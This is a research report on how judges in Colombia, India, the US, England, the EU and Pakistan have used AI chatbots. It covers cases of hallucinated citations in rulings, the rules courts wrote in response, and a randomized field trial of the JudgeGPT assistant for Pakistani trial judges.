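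The ruling, the Juzgado 1º Laboral del Circuito de Cartagena's *Sentencia No. 032* (2023), has eleven numbered parts, and ChatGPT appears only towards the end of the last one. By then Padilla had announced the result, listed the relevant articles of the constitution and identified a precedent, a 2016 judgment in which the Constitutional Court ordered an insurer to waive the same fees for another boy with autism. Padilla had also found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's account of her poverty, and therefore concluded that the fees kept the boy from care and that the insurer had to waive them.

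Padilla then put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT and copied the answers into the ruling.

| Padilla's question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Is a minor with autism exempt from fees for therapies? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 |
| Should judges grant tutelas in these cases? | Probably, if the fee harms the child's right to health, but every case is unique |
| Is the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for families with little money |
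| Has the Constitutional Court decided similar cases favourably? | Yes, but the answer names no judgment |

Padilla wrote that the aim was to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that the chatbot's text was added to the judgment only after it had been checked. The check missed a mistake in the first answer, which attributed the exemption to Law 1753, a national development plan that does not contain it.

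That answer also fitted badly with Padilla's own reasoning. Padilla waived the fees because the family could not pay them, but if ChatGPT had been right about the law, every child with autism would have been exempt, whatever the family's income. ChatGPT's conclusion about this boy was correct, because other laws exempt people with disabilities from fees for their rehabilitation, but the law it cited does not contain that rule.

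### The Constitutional Court's review

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, issued on 2 August 2024. Nobody had complained about ChatGPT, so the court raised the matter itself. It asked whether a judge or an AI had decided the case, and whether the reasons were genuine or the product of hallucinations and bias. Either defect could have breached the right to due process, which in Colombia includes the right to a competent, independent and human judge.

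Padilla testified under oath that he decided the case before using ChatGPT, and that it was a work tool, like a search in a library catalogue. The court also tested ChatGPT 3.5, the version he had used. On 8 March 2024, three court staff logged in from separate devices and accounts. One repeated Padilla's questions word for word, one began each question by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and one claimed to be a law student.

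None of them got the plain "yes" that Padilla had received about the fees. The word-for-word question doesn't mention Colombia, and ChatGPT replied that the rules vary between countries. It told the supposed judge that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. It gave the supposed student a list of factors to check and advised getting legal help.

The court correctly concluded that the answers change over time and with the context a user gives, but three people asking each question once cannot show why the answers changed. OpenAI may have altered the model in the intervening year, or the model may have produced different text by chance. Telling these causes apart would require asking each question many times. The staff member who repeated Padilla's questions also accidentally left one out.

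Some of the court's other evidence is weaker. When its staff asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, it answered that it could not, and the court took this to mean that the tool knows its own limits. But the answer came from the same process that produced the wrong statute, so it is a poor guide to what the tool can do. The court also wrote that about 62 per cent of information online is unreliable, unverified or possibly false, but its footnote leads to the home page of Ireland's statistics office, so readers can't verify the figure there.

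The court held that Padilla's ruling was valid because the judge had determined the result and the applicable law and precedent before using ChatGPT. It still called the use improper and assessed it against three principles.

| Principle | What the judge must do | The court's view of Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell the parties, explain how the tool works and why it is needed, and show where its output appears | Partly met, since printing the questions and answers is not enough |
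| Responsibility | Know the tool, verify what it produces and avoid systems whose workings nobody can inspect | Not fully met, because of the wrong statute and questions without context |
| Privacy | Keep personal data out of outside tools | Met |

The court also said that a judge may ask a general chatbot what autism is or where to look for case law, but not how to resolve a case. By that standard, Padilla should not have asked whether judges should grant these tutelas, even though the answer was harmless.

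Read literally, the responsibility test would exclude almost every commercial chatbot. A judge can't inspect how a large language model turns a question into an answer or confirm, as the court also requires, that its training data are recent and suited to Colombia. Yet the court wrote that banning AI from the courts would be naive, and it left judges to decide how far they could fall short of the test and still comply.

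The court urged all judges to follow twelve principles, including human control and verification of sources, and gave the judgment effect beyond the two parties. It ordered the Superior Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) to publish guidelines within four months.

The court also improved the outcome for the boy. Padilla had upheld an order that covered transport only to his therapies, and the court extended it to all his medical appointments. It also told the insurer to inform clinics about the fee waiver, since the mother had repeatedly had to sort this out herself. These gaps were the ruling's most important flaws for the family, and ChatGPT had not caused them, because Padilla had asked it only about fees.

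### The council's guidelines

The council was already working on the subject when the court issued its judgment. It had surveyed court staff in July 2024, and nearly 92 per cent of respondents wanted guidelines. Diana Alexandra Remolina Botía, the council's president, said the judgment supported the approach the council was building, according to a statement from the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024). The judgment probably influenced the timing of the guidelines more than the council's approach to them.

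The Higher Council of the Judiciary published the guidelines, *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), on 16 December 2024. They sort uses of AI by how much care each needs. Staff may use AI for letters, schedules, presentations and translations. They must review the results in detail when AI searches for case law, transcribes hearings or improves the wording of rulings. The guidelines require special transparency when AI summarises testimony, simulates possible decisions, helps with the reasons for a ruling or assists with decisions on "standardised and recurring legal problems".

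This last group comes close to the judge's own job. The same document tells judges not to use AI when they weigh evidence or solve legal problems, and never to base a decision exclusively on its answers. A judge could reasonably wonder how AI can assist with a recurring legal problem without helping to solve it. The guidance probably means that AI may propose an answer and the judge must decide, but then it is hard to distinguish a judge who checks the proposal from one who always accepts it.

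Under these rules, Padilla's question about earlier judgments would have been acceptable if he had checked the answer in detail. His question about whether to grant the claim would probably have broken them, as would his choice of tool, since the guidelines tell staff to avoid free versions of general chatbots. That rule affects many people, because most of the AI users on the Colombian training course relied on free versions.

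Little is known about how judges have used AI since then. In the clearest public case from 2026, the civil chamber of the Supreme Court, Colombia's highest ordinary court, punished a lawyer for filing a document with legal material that an AI had invented. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* (2026) reports the case, but its headline wrongly presents it as a ruling against employees who use ChatGPT at work. The case is evidence that courts check what lawyers submit, but not of how judges use AI themselves.

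### PretorIA and the queue of tutelas

The Constitutional Court also has an AI project, for a task much further from the judge's decision. Every tutela ruling goes to the court, which picks a small number to review. The court receives 5,000 a day, according to its president, Paola Meneses, in a newspaper headline linked in *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (Sarasua, 2026). At five minutes each, a day's rulings would keep about 52 people busy for eight hours.

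PretorIA is meant to speed this up by classifying the rulings according to criteria that people set in advance. This triage does not involve drafting or proposing a result. *IA e inclusión*, a study of the system by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes it as still in development.

It is unclear whether the court now uses PretorIA regularly. In T-323 the court wrote that nobody had yet created a specialised AI for Colombia's judiciary. The court may have meant only generative tools, but the statement would be odd if PretorIA were an established part of its work. On this evidence, PretorIA does not count as deployed.

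The Padilla case also shows a limit of this kind of software. In April 2023 the judges responsible for selection passed it over. Meneses, another judge and the national ombudsman's office then asked the court to reconsider, mainly because Colombian law had no rules on how judges could use AI, and the court took the case in June. The court's account of this process mentions only people, not software. A classifier with fixed categories could have correctly labelled the case as a dispute about health fees and still missed why it mattered.

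### The bail order in Punjab and Haryana

On 27 March 2023, eight weeks after Padilla's ruling, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in northern India refused bail to a man accused of murder. The victim died in a brutal assault, according to Scroll's *Punjab and Haryana High Court uses ChatGPT for bail order*. According to Verdictum's *Punjab & Haryana HC Turns To AI ChatGPT To Assess Bail Jurisprudence*, Chitkara had asked ChatGPT, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

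ChatGPT replied that bail depended on the circumstances and the local law. It said that people accused of violent crimes involving cruelty might generally count as dangerous or likely to flee, but that the presumption of innocence still applied and a judge could grant bail to someone who posed neither risk. One of its examples was "aggravated assault", a term from American criminal law. Two civil society groups later warned Colombia's Constitutional Court that a model trained mostly on text from richer countries may lean towards North American or European law without the user noticing.

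The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?* reports that Chitkara put the exchange under the heading "Post-Reasoning". He wrote in the order that the ChatGPT passage was not an opinion on the merits and that the trial court should not refer to it, according to a news agency report in Udayavani's *To assess worldwide view on bail in case of assault* (2023). The passage was meant to give a broader picture of the law on bail.

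Press reports described the judge's use of a chatbot in the bail order as probably a first for India. Indian judges have since used generative AI for other legal work, according to *Bench and Bot* (2025), an article on the Indian legal blog SpicyIP, though the bail order remains the article's main example.

### India's official tools and Kerala's ban

India's Supreme Court had official AI tools before ChatGPT existed. SUVAS, introduced in 2019, translates finished judgments from English into other Indian languages, and human translators check the text. The court has published tens of thousands of translated judgments, so SUVAS is very probably in regular use, although the total doesn't show how much of the translation the software does. SUPACE, launched in 2021, was supposed to help judges before they decide a case, by extracting facts from the files and finding precedents. In 2025 the government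 still described it as experimental.

Neither tool would have answered Chitkara's question, and neither came with rules for judges who preferred a chatbot. The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, wrote such rules for its lower courts in its *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in District Judiciary*, dated 19 July 2025. The policy makes no exceptions to its ban on using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*.

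The Kerala High Court's policy covers judges, their staff, law clerks and interns. It applies to personal phones as well as court computers, wherever the person is working, and to legal databases that use AI to find cases. NDTV's *Kerala High Court bans AI tools for decision making in district judiciary* reports that anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action. Courts must also record every use of AI, including which tool was used and how a person verified the output.

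SpicyIP presents the policy as a response to informal use of the kind seen in the bail order. That is plausible as background, but the link is loose because the two courts are in different states and more than two years separate the documents. The policy also binds only the district judiciary, so it would not cover a high court judge in Chitkara's position even in Kerala.

The ban might not have covered the bail order anyway. It forbids using AI to reach a decision, and Chitkara presented ChatGPT's answer as added after the decision. Padilla could have made the same argument. The duty to keep records would have mattered more in both cases, because it applies whether or not the output influenced the result.

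### Two routes to rules

| | Colombia | India |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known ruling | Padilla's, January 2023 | Chitkara's, March 2023 |
| Rules | National guidelines, December 2024 | Kerala's policy, July 2025, for that state's district courts |
| Use of AI in deciding | Allowed as help, never as a replacement for the judge | Forbidden |
| Who records the use | The judge, in the ruling or case file | The court, in a log of every use |

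In both countries, individual judges began using chatbots before their institutions had rules for it. The link between the judges' use and the rules is much stronger in Colombia, where the court that ordered the guidelines was reviewing Padilla's own ruling. Padilla had also acted before the institution in the past. By the judge's own account, Padilla led the creation of an online public counter when the pandemic closed the courts, and the council later adopted the idea.

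The routes differ partly because of how cases move through the courts. Colombia sends every tutela ruling to one court, so a single appeal from Cartagena could lead to rules for the whole country in less than two years. India's high courts make rules for the lower courts in their own states, so a policy like Kerala's spreads only if other courts copy it.

### Did the chatbot change the result?

ChatGPT almost certainly did not change the outcome in Cartagena. Padilla's ruling confirmed one that the lower court had reached without ChatGPT, and the 2016 precedent supported the same result. The Constitutional Court relied heavily on the order in which Padilla's ruling set out its reasoning and on his testimony. This evidence is weaker, because judges don't have to write in the order in which they think, and Padilla had an interest in saying that he decided before consulting ChatGPT.

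Whether ChatGPT affected the bail order is harder to judge because no earlier decision on the same request is available for comparison. It probably made no difference, since its answer gave reasons both for refusing bail and for granting it. SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher, also reads the order as having settled the matter in eight paragraphs before ChatGPT appears.

A chatbot can affect a ruling without changing the result, by making the ruling look better supported. Both judges asked for a second opinion after reaching a view, and both published an answer compatible with that view. It is not known what they would have done if the answer had contradicted it. Padilla could easily have received a less helpful answer, as the Constitutional Court's test showed. If judges tend to publish the answers that support their views and leave out the rest, published rulings will make chatbots seem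 to agree with judges more often than they do.

### What disclosed cases leave out

These rulings prove that judges have used chatbots in real cases and show how they used them, but not how often. In the council's July 2024 survey, more than 900 people reported using AI in their work, and most of them used generative tools. Far fewer Colombian rulings are known to quote a chatbot, though many of those people are not judges and much of their use had nothing to do with rulings. The Constitutional Court observed that the use of these tools had come to light only when judges declared it, so there were probably more cases than were known.

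A judge's use of a chatbot can easily stay hidden. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, reportedly used a paragraph from ChatGPT to summarise an area of law in a judgment, and called it "jolly useful". According to SCC Online, the judgment did not mention this, and the public learned of it only when Birss spoke at a Law Society conference. Invented citations can also reveal that a judge used a chatbot, but a correct summary gives readers almost no sign of it.

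The disclosed cases are few and probably unrepresentative. A judge has little to fear from revealing a question that was asked after the decision and contained no personal data. A judge who asked a chatbot which side should win, and followed the answer, would have good reason not to disclose it. The known cases therefore probably understate how directly judges use chatbots to decide cases. Judges who like new technology may also be overrepresented. Padilla, for example, taught law at a university and had long encouraged students to use technology ethically.

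Colombia's disclosure rules make honest rulings more informative, but they may also discourage judges from disclosing that they used AI. Padilla printed every question and answer, and the Constitutional Court replied that this was not enough, while judges who disclosed nothing received no criticism because nobody knew they had used AI. Kerala's logs could avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on what a judge chooses to put in a ruling, though someone still has to enter each use. If the state published even the totals, they would give a better idea of how often judges use AI than any collection of rulings.

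## Errors in rulings and the rules courts wrote for judges

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. When a senator asked for an explanation, both judges described how AI text got into a binding order. Courts in several countries were already writing rules for judges by then, nearly all based on the requirement that a human decides.

### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

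On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion attributed inaccurate quotes to the defendants, quoted passages that do not appear in the rulings it cited, and described granted motions as denied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A lawyer for CorMedix listed errors in a letter on 22 July, without mentioning AI, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he issued a corrected version in late August and again refused to dismiss the case.

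On 20 July Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, wrongly named people as parties, and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case. After the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order, three days after issuing it, with a backdated corrected version and removed the original from the public docket, the court's official record of the case. In August he called the mistakes "clerical".

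Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. According to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, law professors doubted that either judge would ever say whether AI was to blame. But both replied within about two weeks.

In New Jersey, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals (2025) wrote that this broke both the law school's policy and that of the judge's chambers, which banned generative AI in research and drafting. Neals had told staff about the ban only orally and has since put it in writing. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case (Wingate, 2025).

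Both judges explained that an early draft went onto the docket before its usual review. This is plausible, but the letters are not independent accounts. Several sentences are almost identical, including the statement that the draft should never have been docketed, so the judges probably worked from shared advice. Neither judge wrote whether they had read the draft before its release, so in each case either the judge missed the errors or the order took effect without a judge checking it.

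### How people found the errors

In both cases the losing side found the errors. A company notices when a ruling misquotes it, and a state's lawyers know who is suing the state. Other AI errors are much harder to see, because a summary that omits an awkward fact or a slight misreading of a real precedent looks like ordinary judging. A litigant without a lawyer is also less likely to look up the cited cases. So the known errors are probably the crudest ones, and they can't show how common errors are.

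In 2025, Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, told Senator Grassley that the judiciary does not systematically track nationally how often judges act against litigants over suspected AI errors in court filings. He gave no count of such errors in judges' own rulings.

Courts vary widely in how they handle faulty rulings. Neals reached the same result on the second attempt. Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld Padilla's ruling despite the wrong statute. In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in southern Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in the ruling a chatbot's note offering text ready to copy and paste. The note casts doubt on whether the reasoning was the judge's own, though it doesn't show whether the verdict was right.

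Judges also risk less than lawyers do. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can penalise a lawyer who signs a filing that rests on invented law. Law360 considered both Neals and Wingate unlikely to face discipline. Their main penalty was publicity, which came from a senator rather than the courts.

### What the rules allow and forbid

Judges in England and Wales have had guidance on AI since December 2023. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, who leads the judiciary's work on AI, added a statement on how courts should adopt it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the approach as "cautious but positive".

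Under this statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges must check and approve any AI text they use. The courts have piloted AI on lower-risk work such as transcripts, summaries, chronologies and redaction. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. These limits protect case files but probably make the tools much less useful for legal research unless the court connects them to a legal database.

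The US federal courts sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders, though the task force that wrote it had started work earlier in the year. The courts declined to release the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so the public knows it mainly through Conrad's letter. The task force advises against delegating decisions to AI and urges extreme caution on new legal questions. It recommends that users verify all AI output and leaves them to consider whether to disclose that they used it.

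Unlike the other two, the European Union's AI Act is binding legislation with penalties. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising rulings, so software that removes the customer's name from the judgment in the dispute over loose tiles would not be high-risk. Software that finds a dozen similar judgments probably would be, although Article 6 also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work.

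Before using a high-risk system, a court must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in mid-2026, but CEPEJ reports that EU legislators have postponed them to December 2027.

The Act also has a gap for personal use. It classifies systems largely by the purpose their suppliers intended, and the makers of general chatbots don't usually intend them for judges. A court that officially adapts such a chatbot for legal research may take on the supplier's duties, but the Act is much harder to apply to a judge who uses the same chatbot at home.

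CEPEJ's own guidelines bind nobody. They cover all members of the Council of Europe, however, including the many that are outside the EU.

| | Allowed | Barred | Disclosure by judges | Tools | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 and 2026 | Lower-risk tasks, mostly in pilots so far | Determining outcomes, displacing the judge's reasoning | No duty to describe preparatory work | Approved tools only | None specific to AI |
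| US federal courts, 2025 | Use and experimentation | No outright ban, but advice against delegating decisions | Users consider whether to disclose | Local courts approve them | None specific to AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Ancillary tasks freely, help with deciding under safeguards | Some crime prediction, since February 2025 | Courts must tell people when a high-risk system helps decide about them | High-risk systems must meet set standards | Fines, though each state decides how far they apply to public bodies |
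| CEPEJ guidelines, 2025 | Generative AI where conventional software won't do | Making judges use AI or follow it | Use should be transparent | Warning against unauthorised public tools | None |

The rules differ most on disclosure and least on tasks. Colombia requires judges to say which AI tools they used in a decision, while New Zealand does not, according to *Appendix C*, a comparison by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. Sanctions for judges are rare, and the clearest exception is Kerala's policy, which threatens disciplinary action.

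Several courts ask more of lawyers than of judges. Some federal district courts in California, Texas and Pennsylvania make lawyers declare any AI use and certify that their documents are accurate. In November 2026 a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, required human review of all filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). One argument for treating judges differently is that their published reasons can be tested on appeal, whatever tools helped to write them. But an appeal can't fully replace disclosure, because the parties can't rebut advice they never learn of.

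### Why the American evidence rule stalled

While individual judges were rewriting their office policies, a national committee was trying to write a rule on AI evidence. The rule concerns what parties may present in court, so it would not restrict judges' own use of AI, but the committee's work shows how quickly the federal judiciary can change its formal rules.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains the problem that proposed Rule 707 was meant to solve. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when a witness who isn't an expert runs a facial recognition program and reports the match. Nobody can cross-examine the program. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability test to the program's output.

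The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Some commenters argued that there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts already faced one, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the output.

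In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead, and to require an expert except in unusual cases. It decided to consult technologists before seeking comment on the new draft. The new definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could arguably include much ordinary software.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, which makes mid-2029 the earliest date, six years after the committee started. LCJ, a group that lobbies for defendants in civil cases, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to discuss whether the rule was needed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut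 As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. It cited the burden on litigators, the slowness of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

The committee had reasons to wait. It also has a draft rule on deepfakes (AI-made fake images or recordings), but only fifteen federal judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue. If this is the survey of nearly 1,000 judges mentioned in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026), that is under 2 per cent. The committee plans to keep the draft ready in case the problem grows, but this would shorten the delay only partly, because a finished draft would still have to go through public comment and several rounds of approval.

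This record doesn't show how fast judges take up AI. During the years the committee spent on Rule 707, a majority of the federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey began using AI at work. Neals and Wingate changed their office rules within months, and one appeals court could adopt a rule for its own filings. National rules take longest because more people can object to them.

### Do rules slow adoption or license it?

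Rules slow some uses. In England and Wales, a steering group must assess legal, security and data protection issues before any new AI product or use can go ahead. In the EU, high-risk tools will require paperwork that anonymisers do not. CEPEJ warns that a system that breaks the AI Act is a financial risk, which gives courts a reason to choose simpler tools.

But rules also reassure judges who would otherwise avoid AI altogether. The American guidance was written to permit experiments, and by March 2026 federal judges were trying AI on more kinds of work, despite the previous summer's errors. In England, Birss described in April 2026 how AI suggests ways to anonymise a judgment that the judge has already written, and the judge can accept or ignore each suggestion (New Law Journal, *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*, 2026). The rules make this kind of task safe, since a bad suggestion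 can reveal a name but can't change the outcome of the case.

Brazil's Resolution 615, with its broad low-risk class, points the same way.

The rules probably legitimise shallow uses of AI and slow deeper ones. They also give courts a reason to replace personal chatbots with institutional tools. This is a judgement, because nobody has compared use before and after a rule, and courts that already like AI may be the first to write rules for it. Each of the 94 US federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), so researchers could compare districts that wrote rules early with those that wrote them late, if the districts released usage figures.

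An outright ban may be less effective than it appears. Neals's ban did not stop the intern from using ChatGPT, and it probably gave the intern a reason not to mention it. Training might do more, but Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1 per cent of the judges in the Northwestern survey had not been offered any or did not know whether they had. Of those who were offered it, 73.8 per cent attended.

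### Can anyone check that a human decided?

Almost every set of rules, including China's 2022 Opinions, requires in some form that a human make the decision, but it is hard to tell whether a judge has complied.

A signature is weak evidence that a judge decided a case independently, since judges in Kazakhstan already sign rulings drafted by a robot. Wingate's printouts of the cited cases are better evidence because another person can check them later. They prove that the cases exist and that someone fetched them, but not that the judge read them or reached the decision independently.

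Logs can show, for example, whether a judge asked an AI tool for a summary or for a verdict, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require those systems to keep logs automatically. But logs cover only the tools that a court controls, and they can't show whether the judge had already decided before asking.

Closer checks could also be opposed on principle, because judges deliberate in private so that nobody can put pressure on them. Detailed logs, like those in Shenzhen's system, could let a court president monitor those deliberations. England's guidance protects judges' privacy by not obliging them to describe their preparatory work, but this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to check that a human made the decision.

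Courts could test the rule without watching individual judges by placing known mistakes in a sample of AI drafts for closed cases and counting how many their judges catch. If judges caught nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that they really review the drafts. If they missed many, the rule would still assign blame for a bad ruling but would do little to protect the parties from one. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way to collect data on how AI affects their courts, and no evidence so far that it makes decisions more accurate.

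## Field trials: what changed when courts were given AI tools

A field trial gives a tool to some workers and compares their work with that of similar workers who don't have it. Shenzhen's 50 per cent rise in cases per judge came without such a comparison. Laboratory tests of models as judges don't measure a court's daily output. Few courts have allowed a trial. The largest took place in Pakistan, where researchers built a chatbot for trial judges and randomly chose which ones would get it. A smaller pilot in Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil, tested software that groups similar rulings for clerks, and a study of Chinese courts compared ways of assigning cases to judges.

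### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

For every 100,000 people, the European Union has 22 judges and Pakistan fewer than 2. Pakistan's trial courts had almost 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They evaluated their own tool, and Ash taught the courses that came with it, though they declare no financial interest.

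JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and uses retrieval-augmented generation. Its library holds 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes, cut into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. To answer such a question, the software chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match, and adds the ten best to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. Hidden instructions tell it to cite only the cases it has been given.

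Unlike Brazil's Athos, the search matches keywords, so it can miss a ruling that settles the question in different words. Checking the footnotes won't reveal the missing ruling.

About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 from 118 courts, signed up. The researchers divided them at random into three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
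|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 | – | – |

Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting on JudgeGPT while checking its sources for invented citations.

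### How much judges used it

Judges with targeted training sent about eight times as many prompts as those with generic training, but this overstates the training's effect because most of the targeted group got the tool months earlier. Their course also set five assignments that required AI, and the researchers had promised the most engaged 1 per cent of all participants an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. The gap remains when the groups are compared by time since they got access. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and the others fewer than 50. The gap kept widening long after the three-week course, so the assignments explain only part of it.

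Even 200 prompts in 40 weeks is only five a week, from judges who decide about 27 cases a week.

In a follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, although they had no access to JudgeGPT. Only about a quarter of all participants had been familiar with language models before the trial. The 55 per cent figure doesn't describe Pakistani judges in general, because everyone surveyed had volunteered for a technology course and about 30 per cent of participants didn't answer. The researchers were therefore comparing JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI. Targeted training raised frequent use by a further 13 percentage points.

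### What judges asked

The researchers could read the chat logs, which no survey of judges can replace. On average across 805 judges, conversations divided as follows.

| Request | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal question | 40% |
| Improve text the judge had written | 17% |
| Write new text | 15% |
| Find statutes or rulings | 12% |
| Say how a case should be decided | 8% |
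| Summarise or answer questions about a document | 4% |
| Translate, criticise reasoning, or other | 5% |

One judge described two brothers' dispute over a business that their late father may have owned, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" At least half of the 805 judges made a request of this kind at least once, since the median judge's share of such requests is above zero. In 18 per cent of conversations, the judge left the decision, the reasoning or the whole draft to the software with little guidance, according to a second classification of the same logs.

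Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, and most of the conversations support this. But the Pakistani judges used AI for work closer to the decision itself than American federal judges report doing. Only 1.8 per cent of the American judges said they used AI to make decisions. The shares from Pakistan are approximate, because a model sorted the conversations and some of the requests may have been course exercises. Even so, surveys seem to miss a good deal of use that comes close to deciding cases.

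Targeted training shifted requests towards improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions. The course had warned about such questions because a model is especially likely to invent an answer when the question isn't tied to a particular law or document. A judge can check an edited paragraph by reading it, but has to redo the research to check an answer about the law.

### What happened to the rulings

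Nobody systematically digitises Pakistan's lower-court rulings, so judges submitted about 4,000 of their own as part of the course. Detection software classed 15 per cent of the text in the control group's rulings as AI-written. The share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training and 28 points higher for those who used it after generic training, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The software may mistake formulaic legal prose for AI text, and the comparison covers only 191 judges. If the control group's figure is roughly right, AI text was entering Pakistani rulings even where the court had supplied no tool.

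To measure quality, the researchers had a language model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the trial, without telling it which was which. It preferred the later ruling in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 per cent for the control group. The gap is only marginally significant, and the judges chose which rulings to submit. A language model may also favour prose that another language model has polished. To test the measure, two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 pairs of rulings. They agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as with each other (73 per cent). This supports the model's ratings, but the lawyers did not compare the groups themselves.

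Rulings did not become longer or harder to read, and the researchers found no increase in language biased by gender or religion. In districts with more trained judges, appeals fell by about 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases at the typical level of exposure, from an average of 19, which is too small a change to count as an improvement. This figure covers only appeals within the district courts, because appeals to the High Courts take years.

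### Testing the 6.3 per cent

The trial's best-known result is that courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. To estimate this, the researchers calculated the share of each district's judges who took the first targeted course, in March 2024, and tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year. They did not compare the three groups of judges directly because Pakistan's official yearbooks count cases by district, not by judge. The first group has only 487 judges, and 2024 is the only year of data after they began the course.

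By this calculation, a district would resolve 9,239 more cases if it went from training none of its judges to training all of them. In the median district, 20 per cent of judges had taken the course, which implies 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the 29,201 that an average district resolves. If those judges produced the whole increase, each must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases.

| | Average district | District with median caseload and bench |
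|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per year | 29,201 | 11,731 |
| Judges | 20.4 | 13 |
| Cases per judge | 1,430 | 902 |
| Trained judges, at 20 per cent | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Extra cases per trained judge | 452 | 711 |
| Rise in a trained judge's output | 32% | 79% |

Even the lower figure is hard to believe, because it amounts to two extra cases for every prompt. Judges in the trial spent about 16 hours a week on research and writing, or roughly 35 minutes per case, and the trained ones did not report working longer. For them to fit in 450 more cases, each prompt would have had to save more than an hour of that work, not counting time in hearings, but most prompts asked for information or better wording.

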